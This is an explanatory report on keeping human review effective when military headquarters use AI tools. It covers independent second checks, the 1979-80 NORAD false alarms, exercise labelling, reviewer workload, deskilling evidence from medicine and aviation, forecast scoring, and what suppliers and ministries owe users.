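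Sometimes waiting for a check is more dangerous than acting without one. The unit can decide beforehand which steps staff may take on an unchecked output, and staff should be able to undo those steps. For example, they might load the trucks and brief the drivers while an engineer is still on the way to the bridge to inspect it.

### What makes a second check independent

Suppose a headquarters produces 500 AI-assisted outputs a day and 2% of them are wrong, which makes 10 errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of them leaves 2. What a second reviewer adds depends on how many of those 2 she catches:

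errors left = errors at the start × share the first reviewer misses × share of those the second reviewer also misses

If the first reviewer catches 80% of 10 daily errors, a second reviewer who works independently and also catches 80% leaves 10 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4 errors a day. But if she relies on the same bad source as the first reviewer, she may catch only 10% of what he missed, which leaves 10 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.8 errors a day, even though every document still has two signatures.

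An independent reviewer needs sources that her colleague didn't use. If both of them read the same old survey of a bridge, both will confirm its 50-tonne limit. A recent photograph or a call to a driver who crossed last week could show that the limit is wrong, but another chatbot searching the same folder probably couldn't.

The second reviewer should reach her verdict before she sees the first reviewer's, because a note that reads "Checked, no problems" gives her a reason to look less closely. A review form can hide the first verdict until she has entered her own, much as Kahn and colleagues had West Point cadets answer before seeing any advice. If the two reviewers disagree, they should go back to the source together.

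An independent check also takes time. A reviewer with half an hour to check 30 summaries has one minute for each, which is enough to read the summary but not the report it is based on.

Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to refuse an output. This is difficult if the officer who wants the document also writes her performance report, so reviewers of serious outputs should answer to someone else. Counting refusals is also an easy way for the commander to test whether the reviewer is still checking. If the tool averages 10 errors a day and the reviewer catches 80% of them, she should send back about 8 outputs a day, and she would send back none by chance on only about one day in 3,000. If nothing comes back all day, either the tool has improved a great deal or the reviewer has stopped checking.

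A unit can use seeded errors to measure how independent two reviewers are. Both reviewers separately check outputs containing the same 40 seeded errors, and the tester looks at how many of the first reviewer's misses the second one caught. If the first reviewer missed 8, an independent colleague with the same skill should catch 6 or 7 of those. Suppose she catches only 1 of them, along with 31 of the 32 he caught. Her overall score is 80%, the same as his, but her check adds almost nothing to his. Some errors are hard for everyone, so real pairs will rarely catch as many as two fully independent reviewers would.

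### The false alarm of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, showed a Soviet missile attack that wasn't happening. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) describes the event in memos that the US government has since declassified. A test scenario had entered the live warning display. The staff on duty couldn't tell at first that the warning was false, and the system automatically passed it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

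Within 60 seconds, officials at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, noticed something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the warning satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. Officials concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false and never called the conference that would have brought in the president.

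The cross-check worked because the false data had not reached the sensors. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain that the satellites detected heat from rocket motors, while the radars tracked the missiles. The satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to each command post as well as to NORAD. The other radars reported only to NORAD, so the other command posts could not see their data independently.

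The warning system also graded its checks, with more senior people joining as the threat looked more serious:

| Conference | Who took part | Number from January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts and NORAD's commander | 3,703 routine and 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
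| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None |

(*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a 1981 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, counts a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980.) Nearly every case ended at the first level, once NORAD's commander had judged whether there was a threat, so leaders in Washington dealt with only a handful.

The cross-checks did not prevent every reaction in November. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Defense Secretary Harold Brown still told President Carter that the events were, overall, a considerable reassurance. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was disturbed by what he saw as complacency about such alerts. In 1985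 GAO told Congress that the false warnings of that period had brought US forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

Brown's view has good support for that day, since the comparison with the sensors stopped the error, but it is weaker as a forecast. The National Security Archive summarises an argument by Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor, that the same alarm could have ended worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. During a test, the satellites would have shown real launches, and the officers would have needed longer to tell the false missiles from the real ones.

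In June 1980, a faulty chip caused more false alarms by putting false missile numbers into NORAD's messages. Bomber crews started their engines, although the direct feeds again showed nothing. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command had been instructed to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. His new instructions required him, under most conditions, to compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting the crews.

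Hart and Goldwater nevertheless considered it prudent to start the engines, because the crews would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. Doing so also didn't commit anyone to a nuclear strike, which would have required senior leaders to take many more steps. They also recommended separating the job of deciding whether an attack was under way from the job of responding to it. In an ordinary headquarters, this would mean a planner who needs a route by noon doesn't also certify the bridge on that route.

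### Labels that stay with the information

Investigators never established exactly how the test data got into the live display in November 1979. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that four months of work had failed to reproduce the fault, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. The remedy therefore had to work for both human and computer errors. The Pentagon banned staff from connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, and the Air Force later set up a separate test site for $16 million.

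Simulated data can cause confusion even when everyone follows the rules. In March 1980, operators were testing a new radar site that was not yet in service, and the system treated one simulated target as real. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980), NORAD called a missile display conference about a minute after the test tape started, even though a NORAD general was present at the test.

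The June alarms also began with a routine test. NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. When the chip changed some of the zeros to twos, the test messages looked like warnings of an attack. NORAD then switched to a format that reported only the state of the line.

When AI tools handle information, labels such as "exercise" or "AI-drafted" must stay with it through every copy and summary. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and proposes an urgent response. If the exercise label is lost along the way, an officer receives three consistent documents about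 an event that never happened. The report on the Chinese ship similarly reached its readers in the format of ordinary intelligence.

When someone copies a paragraph from an AI-drafted document, the software should paste the AI label and any survey dates along with it, because a heading on the first page would be left behind. The label needs to be specific, since readers will soon ignore the words "AI-drafted" if they appear on half of all documents. A label such as "AI-drafted. Bridge limits checked by Sgt Ruiz, 4 May. Fuel figures not checked" shows the next reader what still needs checking. Each checker should add to the label instead of deleting it, so that an investigator can later see who checked what.

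Labels can be wrong too. Staff may ignore a genuine warning mislabeled "exercise", which could be worse than a false alarm. Before dismissing a serious report, they should confirm the label with the people running the exercise. They should treat a missing label as "origin unknown".

Eurasia Review recommends testing these safeguards by making mistakes on purpose. Exercise staff remove a label, replay an outdated briefing or send a simulated order towards a protected system, then record what the software blocked and what reached a person. NATO's AI strategy calls for traceability but does not require this test.

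### Questions that make a reviewer look for faults

A reviewer who is asked only whether an output is right can easily find reasons to approve it. Structured questioning gives her a more specific task, such as making the best argument that the output is wrong or listing other explanations for the same evidence. Arguing against the bridge limit could lead her to check the date of the survey. If an output identifies a cargo as nuclear parts, listing other explanations could lead an analyst to consider whether the parts are pumps for a refinery.

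A recent dissertation on military cyber intelligence tested three methods of checking an AI's recommendation with 156 participants. Participants either questioned the recommendation as an opponent would, generated alternative scenarios, used aids for reasoning about probability, or used no method. Adversarial questioning improved decision accuracy the most, by 13 percentage points over no method, and helped even more when the evidence was ambiguous.

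The dissertation gives the size of this effect as 1.30, on a scale where 0.5 usually counts as medium. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 39 people, and the true gain could plausibly be between about 8 and 18 points. The work's academic standing is also somewhat doubtful, because its author, Pokorny, has released another text described as a dissertation. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before a ministry bases its procedures on it. They should also report the results for wrong and right advice separately, since people who practise finding objections may start rejecting good outputs.

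The same dissertation describes 50 exercises in which one team attacked and another defended. Analysts alone detected 46% of the attacks, AI alone detected 39%, and the two together detected 71%. If they had worked independently, with an alarm from either one counting as a detection, they would have caught:

1 − (0.54 × 0.61) = 67%

The combination therefore did about as well as two independent checkers would. This supports using software as an extra check where it makes different mistakes from people, although two checkers will usually raise more false alarms than one.

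The experiment on office work by Ghosh and colleagues weakly supports the same conclusion, because looking for hidden assumptions worked better there than imagining changes to the plan. Asking reviewers to look for a fault may be more useful than asking them to imagine other possibilities, but neither experiment is conclusive.

A unit could try a short check on its serious outputs. The reviewer writes down the most likely way the output could be wrong, names a document that would show it, and opens that document. If this takes three minutes, checking 50 serious outputs a day would take two and a half hours. Staff may learn to write trivial objections, so a supervisor should count how often an objection leads to a correction. A chatbot can suggest objections too, but each one needs a source.

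### When output doubles and staff do not

Checking all 500 outputs once, at six minutes each, takes 50 person-hours a day, which is more than six people working eight hours each. They would catch 8 errors a day, or one for about every six hours of checking. A second, independent round would take another 50 hours and catch 1.6 more, or one for about every 31 hours. If the second reviewers relied on the same bad source as the first, they would catch one error every five days, or one for every 250 hours.

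Reviewers will also reject some good work. If they send back 5% of the 490 correct outputs, someone has to recheck about 25 good documents each day along with the 8 bad ones.

Checkers use their time better when they spend more of it on outputs where an error would do more harm. Suppose an error would be minor in 350 of the 500 outputs, troublesome in 100 and serious in 50, and that 10 of those 50 need a commander's approval. Users spend two minutes checking each of their own outputs. A second person spends six minutes on each of the 150 where an error would be troublesome or serious, a specialist spends 15 minutes on each of the 50 where it would be serious, and the commander spends 10 minutes on each of the 10 that need approval. Suppose also that 2% of the outputs in each group are wrong, that users catch half of their own errors, and that the second person and the specialist each catch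 80% of the errors that reach them.

| | One reviewer checks everything | Graded checks |
|---|---|---|
| Person-hours a day | 50 | 46 |
| Errors that get through each day | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Serious errors that get through | One every 5 days | One every 50 days |

The graded checks let more errors through in total, but nearly all of them are minor. The result depends on the assumed catch rates and on the checks being independent, so a unit should use its own figures.

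Suppose a new tool makes drafting so easy that the headquarters doubles its output to 1,000 a day with the same staff. If 2% are still wrong, that is 20 errors. With one reviewer per output and 50 hours available, the reviewers can check only half of the outputs at six minutes each. The unchecked half contains 10 errors, and reviewers miss another 2 in the checked half, so 12 get through instead of 2, six times as many as before. If the reviewers instead spend three minutes on every output and their catch rate falls to 50%, 10 errors get through, five times as many as before.

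A better tool would only partly solve the problem. If the error rate fell to 1%, the tool would again make 10 errors a day, but the reviewers would still have half as much time to check each output.

A backlog can also build up under graded checks. The specialists have 12.5 hours a day, enough to check 50 serious outputs. If 100 arrive each day, the backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 350 after a week. The commander can find more specialists or limit how many serious outputs staff may submit, for example by having planners submit their two best routes instead of all 20 that the tool suggests. If he does neither, the specialists will probably shorten each check to keep up, and the unit will take on more risk without anyone deciding to.

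### Whether approval becomes a formality

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on military AI that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance raised the problem of a human who serves as little more than an approval button, and Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA pointed to the shrinking time for decisions. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) had announced the hearing for 16 September 2026 and listed the erosion of human control over life-and-death decisions among its topics.

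The five witnesses came from human rights groups and research institutes. Nobody from the Pentagon or a supplier testified, so people at the hearing could not compare the critics' account with one from anyone now responsible for these approvals.

The Pentagon's usual answer is that people remain in charge. Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones, according to Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. This would be true even of an officer who approved every target without reading about it. (A later section covers commanders' legal duties.)

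Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that simply placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security, but also that more human control is sometimes less safe. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the pilot watches closely but keeps his hands off the control stick, because the computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. But the Navy can see immediately whether a launch has worked, and it has many launches to learn from. A headquarters may not learn for months, if ever, that it struck the wrong building, so it has much less evidence for leaving the decision to the software.

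The main reply to the critics is that speed can free time for review. Kahn writes that AI could, in a perfect world, take over technical details and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the laws of war. Whether this happens depends on how the headquarters uses the time saved. Suppose staff spend five hours preparing 60 target nominations, and reviewers then have two hours to check them, or two minutes each. If a tool cuts preparation to 10 minutes and reviewers get the time saved, they have nearly seven minutes for each nomination. If the headquarters instead submits 240 nominations and keeps the two-hour review, they have 30 seconds for each.

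A tool that compiles target lists saves time for the staff who used to compile them, but the shortage may be of lawyers, imagery specialists or experts on civilian harm. Before the Minab strike, Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk to one person, and compiling lists faster would not have given that person more time.

Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions and for independent boards to investigate every AI-related failure. Mandatory verification will achieve little if reviewers don't have enough time for it. The boards should also examine a sample of approvals that caused no known harm, because a reviewer can approve 100 targets without checking them and happen to be right each time.

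A commander can find out whether approval has become a formality before an accident happens. She can record how long reviewers spend on each nomination, how many they send back and how many errors planted as a test they catch. If all three figures are falling while the tool is wrong as often as before, she can cut the number of nominations that day so that reviewers have more time for each one.

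## Keeping human judgment in practice

An engineer can catch a chatbot's mistake about a bridge only if she can still assess a bridge herself. If she leaves such work to the tool for long enough, she may lose that ability, a process researchers call deskilling. Her unit might not notice for years, because the work she produces with the tool still looks good.

### How people lose a skill to a tool

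Suppose four logistics officers together write 20 fuel estimates a month, and then a tool starts drafting 18 of them. Each officer now writes about one estimate every two months and otherwise approves the tool's drafts. Approving an estimate gives her less practice than writing one, because the draft already specifies which road the convoy will take and how long the trucks will idle.

An officer who relies on the tool also gets less feedback on her own judgment. If she predicts that a convoy will burn 9,000 litres of fuel and it burns 12,000, she has a reason to ask what she overlooked. When the prediction came from the tool, she can blame the tool without learning anything about convoys.

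Junior officers may never learn to judge estimates themselves. A colonel who can tell at a glance that an estimate is too low probably wrote hundreds of them as a lieutenant. If today's lieutenants only forward the tool's estimates, the army may not discover that they lack this skill until they are colonels.

### Doctors who used AI to find growths

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done there without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

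Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 unaided examinations before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the 648 unaided examinations afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

The clinics' workload changed as well as their software. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. If the busier doctors hurried, they would have found less even without any loss of skill.

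The detection rate with the software switched on was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

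Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. In both groups, the difference between before and after could be due to chance. The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, found no decline in unaided work over three years and more than 4,700 matched cases at one centre, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. However, the study team included people who had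 developed the software.

The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall of about five percentage points. The software also made no detectable difference to their results while they had it, so they may never have relied on it. Pedersen and colleagues instead suggest that the Polish fall may have been a temporary lapse in attention, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the doctors they tested had stopped using it.

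*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The military job most like colonoscopy is searching drone footage with software that draws boxes around vehicles. The Polish study is a good reason to measure how often analysts doing that job spot vehicles without the software, but it is much weaker evidence that using AI erodes the skill of writing intelligence assessments.

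### Pilots who relied on automation

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well by hand, though most rarely practised without any aids. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without the computer's map and deciding what to do next. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a navigation error.

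The researchers also introduced faults and secretly disabled the warnings for them. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the others. Twelve strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not made the comparison.

Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors. Following what the automation does may therefore help preserve a skill, although attentive people may be better navigators to begin with. The study had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group without automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. But Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment in which people learned to fly on instruments and then stopped for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly.

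Manual skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a manual approach and found that recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, did worse than short-haul pilots.

Planning a convoy is more like navigating an aircraft than holding it level, because the planner has to keep track of a changing situation and notice when something doesn't fit. The studies of pilots are therefore a reason to expect planning skills to need regular practice, even among officers with decades of service. The studies can't establish how often officers need to practice, because staff officers face more varied problems than pilots and take longer to learn how their decisions turned out.

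### Writing and analysis with language models

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems. The researchers randomly gave 191 of them an AI assistant that already had the answers, then removed it without warning. On three further problems, those people did worse and persisted less than people who had worked alone throughout.

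Results for writing and study are mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises several experiments:

- Fan and colleagues (117 people) found that ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned.
- Barcaui (120 people) gave a surprise test after 45 days. People who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than people who had studied in the traditional way.
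- Contractor and Reyes (211 people) found the opposite. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect, and most of the gain was still there a week later.
- Liu and colleagues (1,222 people in several trials, probably including the one on fractions) found that help harmed later unaided work, mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

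How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the study by Contractor and Reyes, people who asked it for explanations kept their gains after it was removed, while people who had it write text lost theirs. But participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn to begin with.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who chose to use AI on logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had not used it. Their results with AI also overstated how well they would do alone. A major who judges a lieutenant only by AI-assisted reports could likewise overestimate how well the lieutenant would do without AI.

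These experiments most closely match the situation of a lieutenant still learning to write assessments. They lasted weeks at most, so they are poor evidence about experienced officers who use a tool for years. No published study appears to have tested how well military staff work unaided before and after months of using an AI tool. The experiments with cadets, pilots and Israeli personnel measured how readily people followed advice rather than how well they worked without it.

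### Which skills are worth practising

Practising work that a machine does faster can seem like a waste of time. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people can turn their attention to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

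A unit can therefore let a skill lapse if no one needs it to check the tool and the unit wouldn't need it to fight without the tool.

| Skill | Needed to check the tool? | Needed to fight without it? | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting slides | No | No | None |
| Wording an award citation | No, the supervisor only needs the facts | No, the award can wait | None |
| Summarising a long report | Yes, to notice what is missing | Sometimes | Frequent for juniors, occasional for others |
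| Identifying vehicles in imagery | Yes | Yes | Regular |
| Estimating a convoy's fuel | Yes | Yes | Regular, sometimes against the clock |

The two questions can call for different standards. An officer checking an estimate has to see that 9,000 litres is too low, but her own calculation can take an hour. During a network failure, she may have to finish it in ten minutes.

Dividing work between officers and AI tools by comparative advantage raises output this month, but by next year nobody may have the skills that the tools replaced. Practicing those skills for two hours a week takes 5% of a 40-hour week. If a tool saves an officer six hours a week, she still saves four after practicing.

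### Regular work without the tool

Voluntary practice does not cover every skill. Of the 16 pilots in the simulator study, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off to maintain their skills, but none practised the older method of navigation. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods of "AI-off practice", in routine work or in simulation.

A logistics section could have each officer do one real fuel estimate a week without the tool. The section should choose the estimate at random, because officers who choose for themselves may pick the easy ones. The officer then runs the tool, compares the two estimates and investigates any large difference before the section uses either. The section still benefits from the tool, and the officer learns what she missed.

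Lieutenants need more of this work. They might write half of their first drafts themselves for the first six months, and ask the tool for hints or criticism instead of finished text. These amounts are guesses to test, because none of the studies establishes how much practice is enough.

According to Casner and colleagues, pilots who want to keep flying on instruments may go no more than six months without practice. A military unit could adopt a similar rule and let an officer approve fuel estimates only if he has made one himself in the past three months.

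### Writing a forecast first and scoring it later

Before opening the tool, an analyst can write down her own forecast as a probability with a date, such as "80% chance that at least one enemy battalion crosses the river by Friday." Unlike "The enemy may cross the river soon," this forecast is specific enough to score, provided someone other than the analyst decides on Saturday whether the crossing happened.

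The Brier score can be used to test people's forecasts as well as a tool's confidence figures. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Suppose the analyst gives an 80% chance that the battalion will cross and the tool gives 60%. If the battalion crosses, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the tool scores 0.16. If it stays put, she scores 0.64 and the tool 0.36. The analyst can expect her best average by giving the probability she believes, since overconfidence and needless caution both worsen her expected score. This is useful practice for national security officials, who are often badly overconfident when judging uncertainty.

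The analyst should also do better than someone who knows only how often the event usually happens. If battalions cross in one week out of five, someone who says 20% every week will average 0.16, so the analyst has to score below 0.16.

A short run of forecasts is a poor measure of skill. An analyst whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time will average a Brier score of 0.16 in the long run. Over 20 such forecasts, her average will vary by luck, falling between 0.07 and 0.25 about 19 times in 20. A unit should wait for at least 100 forecasts, which takes about eight months at three a week, before it gives much weight to anyone's average.

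Recording the analyst's first forecast, the tool's forecast and her final forecast helps. Suppose their average error scores are 0.21, 0.17 and 0.15, where lower is better. The analyst does worse than the tool on her own, but does better than it when she combines its forecasts with her own judgment. If her final forecasts scored 0.19 instead, she would be overruling the tool in the wrong cases.

Some forecasts can't be scored fairly. If the commander destroys the bridge because the analyst predicted a crossing, the enemy's failure to cross doesn't show that the analyst was wrong. The unit should leave such cases out of the scoring and review the analyst's reasoning instead.

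### Exercises with a lost or faulty tool

In the first kind of exercise, the controllers switch the tool off without warning partway through planning, and the staff have to finish the convoy order with maps, printed tables and the telephone. The time they take means little unless the unit also knows how long the job took before it had the tool. Suppose a convoy order used to take 90 minutes, takes 20 with the tool and now takes three hours without it. The tool saves 70 minutes, but the staff have lost enough skill that working without it takes 90 minutes longer than it used to.

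Part of that loss may come from missing information rather than lost skill. A planner who remembers exactly how to estimate fuel still can't do it if the only stock figures are on a network that is down. The first exercise will probably produce a list of documents to print every morning.

The exercise should also cover bringing the tool back into use. After a day offline, its map may be missing every movement since the failure, and tired staff will be tempted to trust it again immediately.

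A faulty tool is harder to deal with than a missing one, because the staff get no signal to change how they work. The controllers might leave one depot out of the stock report, or lower the tool's fuel estimates by 2% each day until a convoy runs out of fuel. They should record what the staff do after someone notices the fault. All the pilots with the lagging altimeter noticed a problem, but nearly a third never compared the altimeter with another instrument. Staff should get credit for going back to the source and holding the order, not for just remarking that the figure looks odd.

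The faults used in practice also have to vary. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings at their airline did no better in the simulator than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. Similarly, staff who have only practised spotting old dates may still not notice that a depot is missing.

### Reviewing decisions with experienced officers

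An analyst can learn from her scores that she was wrong, but not why. Once a week, an experienced officer can ask a junior officer to explain a recent decision she prepared, including what she knew, what she doubted and what would have changed her mind. After she answers, he describes what he would have looked at. For example, he might have called the depot because its records always run two weeks late.

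When staff review past decisions, they should discuss the reasoning before the result, because people tend to judge a decision kindly when it ended well. They should include some decisions where they followed the tool and nothing went wrong, since a convoy, for example, may have arrived only because the weather held.

Such reviews take only thirty minutes a week, but the case for them rests on the value of feedback in general, so a unit should test whether they help its own staff.

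### Telling whether the programme works

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI as two separate indicators. Ideally, the unit gives its first unaided test before the tool arrives. It can prepare two sets of ten problems, give each half of the staff a different set, and swap the sets six months later. Swapping keeps a harder set from being mistaken for a loss of skill, as a change of patients could have been in the Polish clinics. The tester should also record how long people take, since hurried work can look like a loss of skill too.

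To find out whether practice helps, the unit can randomly assign half the staff to the practice schedule while the rest work as usual. Suppose 80% of answers are right in the practice group and 70% in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the tester needs nearly 300 answers from each group, which means about 30 people per group answering ten problems each. Smaller units would have to pool their results. If the group without practice is still doing as well after a year, the commander can cut the schedule.

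### When a whole staff comes to one view

Suppose five analysts each judge independently whether the enemy will attack, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, because their mistakes partly cancel out. If all five instead adopt the answer of one model that is right 80% of the time, the group's accuracy falls from about 84% to 80%, even though each analyst is right more often. Real analysts are never fully independent, since they read the same reports and attended the same schools, so the loss would be smaller in practice.

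A staff can check whether a tool is making its planners' estimates converge. Each planner writes down how many days the enemy needs to reach the river, once before anyone opens the tool and again afterwards. If the estimates ranged from two to nine days before and from four to five afterwards, the tool has narrowed them. That is welcome if the average has also moved closer to what later happens, so the unit should compare both averages with the actual result over many questions.

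People may hide their disagreement from those who outrank them. A captain who doubts the tool's answer may keep quiet once the colonel has praised it. On the Vincennes, a crew member did suggest that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but it made no difference. Written estimates help because the captain records his view before he knows the colonel's. In the discussion, the most junior person can speak first and the commander last. The commander can then ask the person whose estimate differs most from the tool's answer to explain why.

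Yee-Kuang Heng, who studies how governments use AI tools in decisions to go to war, argues that training individuals is not enough. He also proposes "challenge functions", which make it part of someone's job to question assumptions. Institutions would support these functions with audit trails, a culture that accepts challenge, and links with other agencies and allies. Britain's Ministry of Defence took a similar approach after an official inquiry criticised the government's decisions before the Iraq war. Its 2018 handbook, *The Good Operation*, encourages planners to use outside views and red teams, which argue against a plan.

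Heng does not test these proposals in an experiment. Challengers need the same independence as a second reviewer, including their own sources and a superior other than the planner. But a challenger in a distant office may not see the plan in time. Challengers can also be wrong, so the unit should score their forecasts the same way as everyone else's.

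## What suppliers, defence ministries and commanders each have to provide

A clerk can learn to check a chatbot's answers, but the supplier has to disclose changes to the model, the ministry that buys the tool has to hire auditors, and the commander has to give staff enough time to check. When one of them doesn't, the job usually falls to the clerk, who doesn't have the authority or time to do it.

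### What to ask of a supplier

A supplier should test the tool on the actual military task, with the kind of people who will use it. A claim such as "94% accurate on supply questions" usually describes the model working alone. At that rate, 60 of every 1,000 answers are wrong. If clerks catch 85% of those errors, they miss 9, but if they catch only 30%, they miss 42. A slightly less accurate tool may therefore be safer if its errors are easier to see.

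The supplier also has to describe known failures in terms a clerk can act on. If the supplier warns that the tool "often misreads tables that run onto a second page", the clerk knows which pages to check. A general warning that it "may produce inaccurate information" is less useful because it applies to every language model.

A supplier that quotes a failure rate should name the model tested and give the date of the test. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Suppliers have since released newer models, so a buyer should ask for results from the same test on the model in the contract.

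Suppliers don't always give this kind of information, even to the armed forces. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force office told congressional auditors that its industry partners weren't transparent about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models.

A supplier should give a month's notice before changing a model, list what the new version does worse as well as better, and keep the old one running in the meantime. It should also keep logs of each request, the passages the tool retrieved, the model version and the answer. Investigators need these logs to trace an error such as the one about the Chinese ship.

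The ministry has to secure access to the logs when it signs the contract. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency could not share some outputs of a mapping model with its partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights at the start.

Finally, when the tool goes wrong, users need to reach engineers, not just a help desk that resets passwords. If a chatbot starts citing cancelled regulations on a Friday evening, the engineer on call must be able to reproduce the fault, warn other customers and restore the previous version.

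#### What the companies say they provide

The main suppliers' public documents cover part of this. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which report how they tested a model and what weaknesses they found. Google and xAI publish model cards, which are usually shorter. These documents mostly cover general abilities and dangerous uses, so they are of little use for estimating how many false regulation numbers a supply clerk will pass on.

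The companies' commercial documentation also covers model changes. OpenAI lets developers keep using a dated version of a model for a time, Google lists retirement dates for versions of Gemini, and Anthropic has promised at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. These terms mainly help developers, and someone using an ordinary chat page may get a new version without choosing it.

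Palantir supplies software that runs other companies' models, so it offers customers a tool for writing test cases and rerunning them when a model changes, and sends engineers to work alongside them. This gives an armed force the means to test, but someone in the force still has to write the cases.

These descriptions all come from the sellers, and military contracts may promise more or less. A ministry should ask for each item in writing and test it before paying, for instance by requesting the full log of one wrong answer.

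### The Anthropic dispute and the people using Claude

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model that the Pentagon allowed in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). US Central Command used it through Maven in the opening days of the war with Iran. Claude's users then learned that they would have to give it up for reasons unrelated to their work.

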